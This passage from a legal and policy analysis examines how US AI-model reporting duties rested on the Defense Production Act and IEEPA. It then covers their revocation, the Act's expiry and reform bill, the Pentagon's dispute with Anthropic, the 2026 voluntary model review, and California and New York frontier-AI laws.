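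Buchanan's remark in January 2024 that companies "need to meet that bar" before release, however, suggests that at least some officials wanted assurance that a model was safe, which a report alone could not give them. They may have wanted something between a report and a licence, such as compulsory testing to a common standard, which section 705 did not clearly provide for.

The powers available to officials also depend on how boldly they read a statute. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had asserted expansive authority to regulate access to AI models, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic earlier that year also relied on a bold reading. Biden's lawyers read their powers more cautiously, which was a policy choice.

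The draft that Semafor described in September would have required cloud companies to report any customer who bought computing power beyond a threshold. In Semafor's example, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, would have had to report a start-up that rented its servers to build a competitor to ChatGPT. By 30 October, the reporting duty covered only foreign customers.

This fits the idea that lawyers chose IEEPA first and then had to find a foreign interest in each transaction, but there are at least two other explanations. An American developer above the threshold already had to report its own training under subsection (a), so a second report from its cloud provider would have added little unless the developer was hiding something. Officials may also have been mainly concerned with China. Fortune (2024) described the proposed cloud rule as an escalation of the technology conflict with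 Beijing, and wrote that Washington could use it to cut off an important way for Chinese companies to get computing power.

The law did not require the change either. Section 705 applies to any person, so BIS could have sent cloud providers questionnaires about their American customers, subject to the privacy laws. IEEPA probably made a foreign-only rule convenient, and the overlap with subsection (a) made it acceptable.

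The case that the law shaped the order is much stronger for security and consumer harm, because officials' wider aims are on record. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that AI could copy a voice from three seconds of sound. Biden wanted to protect older Americans from telephone scams that used copied voices. Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing the White House to address discrimination and other present harms.

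The order addressed all of these subjects, but mostly by instructing agencies. It told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling and watermarking fake images, which does not require private companies to label anything. But developers of models that might help with biological weapons had to answer questions under threat of prosecution. Biden apparently cared a great deal about voice-cloning scams, but they would have been hard to present as a defense industrial base issue.

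The choice of a compute threshold widened this gap. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, told Semafor that facial recognition and other tools people had already used to cause harm need far less computing power than large language models, and would probably fall below any threshold. He called the approach "very shortsighted" with regard to harm. The threshold was better suited to the dangers RAND had emphasised, which come mainly from the most capable models.

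Other laws explain part of the difference. The FTC can already pursue fraud, and civil rights laws can apply to discrimination whether or not a company uses AI. Officials therefore needed a new duty less for those harms than for dangerous models. Even so, existing law would not have helped them learn in advance which products made voice fraud easier, and they had no power like section 705, which Commerce could use, to ask for such information.

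### How unusual was this?

Presidents have often found new uses for the Defense Production Act. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Schadlow (2025) counts hundreds of uses, some more closely related to defense than others. But much of the act's use is routine. According to CSET, the Defense Department places about 300,000 priority orders a year under Title I, which Congress wrote for that purpose.

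The infant formula shortage of 2022 is closer to the AI reports. Abbott Nutrition closed a large factory in February because of contamination, and in May Biden used Title I to make suppliers send ingredients to formula producers first. Mehra objects that officials had three months to plan but didn't. By the definition above, the purpose of this action was more improvised than that of the AI order, since nobody had proposed using a defense statute for a formula shortage, whereas Baker had proposed using section 705 for AI. The method was less improvised, because priority orders were already routine.

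Jimmy Carter's use of the Act in the 1970s shows how a new use of a law can become ordinary. During the energy crisis he used it to fund research into synthetic fuels, a different purpose from the weapons production of 1950. In 1980, as Mehra recounts, Congress added energy production to the Act's definition of national defense, so later presidents no longer had to stretch the statute to cover it. Congress has not added reports on the safety of AI models to that definition.

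## How long duties built on older authority last

During the energy crisis, Congress eventually wrote Carter's improvised purpose into the Defense Production Act. It never did the same for the AI reports, which depended on Biden's order, on a statute with an expiry date, and on how later officials chose to use that statute.

### Revocation

Trump cancelled the 2023 order on the day he took office, 448 days after Biden signed it. He did this in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not have to consult the public, win a vote or show that the reports were unlawful.

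The revocation ended the president's instruction to the Commerce Department but not the legal authority it relied on. Section 705, Obama's order delegating it and BIS's survey regulations all stayed in force, so BIS could send AI developers a new questionnaire without a new presidential order. The bureau still surveys other industries. Newsroom America lists under the DPA a November 2026 announcement that BIS and the Pentagon will survey about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

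The answers BIS collected in early 2024 also remained confidential by law, because that protection comes from the statute. In principle, a company that wilfully withheld information from that survey could still be prosecuted, since section 705 itself makes refusal a crime.

Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it, so three days after the revocation Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own AI policy. If BIS had finalized its quarterly reporting rule before 20 January 2025, companies would have had to keep filing until BIS repealed it. Repeal might have taken only a few months, because the DPA exempts its regulations from the usual federal rulemaking statute and generally requires 30 days for public comment. Congress could also have struck down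 a rule that recent under the Congressional Review Act.

On the cloud side, the AI training reports and the extra provisions on foreign resellers lost their presidential mandate. The 2021 cloud order survived because Trump's list of rescissions contained only Biden's orders and memoranda. It still depends on the cyber emergency that Obama declared, which the president must renew by 1 April each year. Trump renewed the emergency in 2025, and that June he amended Obama's order so that its sanctions apply only to foreign persons. He very probably signed the 2026 renewal, since the Treasury's sanctions on foreign hackers depend on the same emergency.

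### The DPA's expiry date

A president can extend an IEEPA emergency by signing a notice, but only Congress can extend the DPA. The Act has had an expiry clause since 1950, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The two most recent renewals before 2025 lasted five and six years. Since then, Congress has extended the Act for a few months at a time.

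| Date | Event | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The six-year extension runs out | None; the Act lapses |
| 12 November 2025 | Trump signs a funding law that also revives the Act | 30 January 2026 |
| 18 December 2025 | Trump signs the annual defense authorization act | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Trump signs another temporary funding law | 11 December 2026 |

The DPA's lapse in autumn 2025 lasted about six weeks and coincided with a government shutdown. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) indicates that the same law, which included funding and other extensions, ended both. The December extension was part of a defense bill. The White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025) describes that bill but does not mention the DPA.

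The latest extension of the DPA is one sentence in a long bill. Section 2004 changes the date in the DPA's expiry clause from "September 30, 2026" to "December 11, 2026", and falls between provisions on food aid and on fees for regulating toxic substances. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record, began as a measure on trade with Africa, but the Senate replaced its text with a package of temporary funding and extensions. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the package by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) reports that Trump signed it on 2 September.

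The Act will therefore lapse again after 11 December 2026, the day government funding also runs out, unless Congress extends it. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that lawmakers had a handful of working days left and would most likely pass another temporary funding measure, lasting until February or March. That measure would need a clause extending the DPA, as the September law had, because funding an agency does not change when its powers expire.

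A permanent lapse of the DPA seems unlikely. The Pentagon's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year includes about $30.4 billion for work under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and few members of Congress want to abolish it. But Congress may not renew the Act on time, even when the need for it is obvious. It was out of force from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War.

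For an AI developer, the more likely problem is an interruption. If BIS's quarterly rule had become final and Trump had left it in place, its 15 October deadline would have fallen inside the 2025 lapse. A company planning a large training run would have had to ask its lawyers whether it still had to tell the government.

### The survey power during a lapse

How long the duties last depends on two clauses that are hard to reconcile. Section 717 of the Defense Production Act sets the expiry date and exempts some parts of the Act from it. The Congressional Research Service lists four permanent sections, and Section 705 is not one of them. The four sections ban wage and price controls without further authorisation from Congress, protect companies that comply with the Act from some lawsuits, allow voluntary agreements with industry, and set up the review of foreign investments.

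Section 705, however, lets the president use the survey power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter".

A company could argue that section 717 ends section 705 along with most of Title VII, leaving no power for the two-year clause to extend. The government could reply that this reading would make the clause useless, a result courts generally try to avoid, and that Congress wrote the clause for this one power, whereas the expiry date covers most of the Act. The government has the better argument, though the company's has some support because section 717 does not exempt section 705.

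If the government is right, officials could have kept demanding information until 30 September 2027, even if Congress had not revived the Act in November 2025. If the Act expires on 11 December 2026, they would have until 11 December 2028.

It is less certain what officials could ask in that period. Their questions must still help to enforce or administer the Act. They could plainly check whether a company had performed an old contract or answered an earlier survey truthfully. A new study of the AI industry would be harder to justify, because such a study usually helps officials decide whether to use powers under Titles I and III, which would no longer exist. The government could point out that section 705 expressly permits industry studies, and that officials might need one to advise Congress on renewing the Act. That argument would support a single questionnaire better than quarterly reports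 with no end date.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

Congress could also keep the DPA but narrow its survey power. H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would do this by limiting industry studies to "essential" information. It would also extend the DPA to 30 September 2031, so any new reporting duty would have nearly five years before Congress had to renew the DPA again.

The bill would raise the maximum fine to $100,000 both for refusing to answer and for wrongly disclosing a company's information, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The second increase might matter more to developers. An official who leaked how developers guard their model weights could do far more damage than a $100,000 fine could repair, but the higher fine would at least give that official more to lose.

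A separate provision would stop the president from using the survey power to obtain "sensitive personally identifiable information", which the bill defines as information that could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness if lost or disclosed without authorisation. Red-team results and the size of a computing cluster would not normally qualify, but a list of the employees who can access a company's model weights might. The ban would affect cloud customers most. If officials questioned cloud providers under section 705 instead of IEEPA, they could probably still obtain the number of large customers a provider has, but not an individual customer's passport and payment details.

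The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the interagency committee that coordinates use of the DPA. It would have to consider six fields, including artificial intelligence, and would analyse how such technologies affect activities essential to national defense. A study for the subcommittee could give BIS a clearer statutory reason to ask about AI than Biden's officials had in 2023, though BIS would still have to show that each answer was essential.

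The bill's prospects are mixed. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on 4 March 2026 and formally reported it on 15 April, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record. No senator had introduced a matching bill by 13 August. The House bill's sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson, also proposed adding its whole text to the annual defense bill, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). But when the Act neared expiry in September, Congress extended it without making other changes. Short extensions give lawmakers time to negotiate reforms like these, but also make it easy to postpone them.

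### From compelling information to compelling supply

The government can use the DPA to threaten AI companies in a different way even if the statute doesn't change. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in a dispute over Claude. The company had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth had Title I in mind.

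A priority order under Title I normally moves a buyer to the front of the queue for something the supplier already sells. A steel mill that has promised its next thousand tonnes to a carmaker, for example, may have to deliver them to a shipyard first. Title I is an awkward fit for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was over conditions of use. Commerce's regulations on priority orders let a supplier turn down a customer that will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and weapons were such terms. The Pentagon could have answered that limits on how the armed forces use a product are not terms of sale in the ordinary sense. An order to build a version of Claude without its usual safeguards would have been even harder to defend, because Anthropic did not sell such a product.

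No court had to decide this, because the Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under laws meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while a divided appeals court upheld another, under a different law, on 25 September. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. The designation conflicts with the earlier threat, since the Pentagon first treated Claude as essential and then as too risky to buy.

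The reporting requirement in Biden's order did not let anyone demand access to Claude. Answering a survey does not change a company's product or customers, whereas a valid priority order requires the company to work for a customer it may have wanted to refuse.

Section 705 exists partly to support the Act's other powers. Its confidentiality rule restricts whom officials may tell about an answer, but does not clearly stop them from using the answer to decide which company should receive a Title I order. Reports on the most capable models and largest clusters would help them decide. Nothing public suggests that Hegseth used the 2024 answers, and he hardly needed them to know about a model the Pentagon was already using. But a developer deciding how frankly to describe its models in a future survey would have to consider how else the government might use the description.

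The use of the Act's financing powers has drifted in a similar way. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and so became its largest shareholder. The company's filings cited section 303 of the DPA, which allows purchases and subsidies but does not mention buying shares.

H.R. 7688 would limit both kinds of use. It would bar the government from acquiring 15% or more of a company's equity through the DPA, and would allow Title I orders only in response to a declared national emergency or natural disaster, or a public health emergency. The second limit might not have protected Anthropic for long, because many national emergencies are in force, including one over cyberattacks, and a president could try to connect an order for an AI model to one of them.

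### The voluntary review of 2026

Trump's administration addressed frontier AI again in June 2026 without using either of the statutes Biden had relied on. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency and other bodies were to develop classified tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and the results would determine which models were "covered frontier models". Officials had until 1 August to work out the details in a voluntary framework.

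When a company takes part, officials can test its model themselves before others have it, rather than read the developer's account of its tests as they did under Biden's order. The review concentrates on cyberattacks, whereas Biden's officials also asked about biological weapons and about models that might copy themselves. The Congressional Research Service points out that the review will miss models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers.

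Because the order does not invoke any statute, it cannot expire with the DPA, and Congress cannot weaken it by amending section 705. But any president can revoke it as easily as Biden's was revoked, and a company can stop cooperating. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

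Events that month made the word "voluntary" doubtful. Within two weeks of the order, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center called a "chaotic" ban. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations the government had vetted. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took both cases as proof that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* more cautiously described a "shadow AI policy" that officials make company by company without stating the rules.

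Neither case proves that the review itself is compulsory. Officials restricted Fable through a separate action, and a company may agree to a request for many reasons, including wanting to keep government contracts. But after what happened to Anthropic twice in five months, developers had good reason to think that refusing a review might hurt them.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not release it, according to the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments.

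The secrecy makes the review especially vulnerable to use for other ends. Section 705 sets a purpose for the government's questions and a penalty for leaking the answers, and anyone can read BIS's 2024 draft to see what it would have asked. But the review's framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials may use what they learn about a model to restrict its sale, pick a favoured supplier or press a company in an unrelated dispute. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test for hacking ability would help developers train their models to pass it. Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the tests classified but publishing a measure of computing power or capability, so developers would know whether a review applies to them. This would restore one of the few clear advantages of Biden's 10²⁶ threshold, which was that companies could calculate for themselves whether they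 met it.

### State laws written for AI

California and New York took the slower route of passing statutes on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the payments and regulation news site The Paypers, California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York will apply similar duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but will give them only 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation in New York can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

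Part of Biden's order survives in these laws. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, the interim figure in the 2023 order. The total includes computation used to refine the model later, which BIS's draft left open whether to count. California also requires large developers to send its emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. These summaries are normally due every three months, and BIS had also proposed quarterly reports.

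A president cannot revoke the California or New York law, and neither law depends on Congress to renew the DPA. The text of each duty also states its purpose, so state officials do not have to justify a safety report as a study of industrial capacity. Neither state has the power to use the reports to place priority orders for the Pentagon.

State legislatures can change their laws, however, and developers can lobby them. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after agreeing with legislators to cut these to $1 million and $3 million and to bring the law closer to California's. The companies most affected thus secured lower fines before the law took effect. Amendments can also add duties. Illinois followed with a law that will require annual independent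 audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These state laws cannot fully replace the federal reports. They rely heavily on published documents, and a developer will not publish exactly how it protects its weights or where its security is weak. State officials generally lack the classified intelligence needed to judge whether a foreign government could steal a model. The states have also not tried to list the large computing clusters, as Biden wanted, and a single state would struggle to question a company that does no business there.

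Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, a risk that a federal reporting duty does not face. Congress could therefore replace all of these state duties at once with stronger ones, or remove them. Trump cannot override state laws by executive order, but in December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The states would have to defend them against claims that the laws burden interstate commerce or, as in the case over California's online child-safety reports, compel companies to speak.
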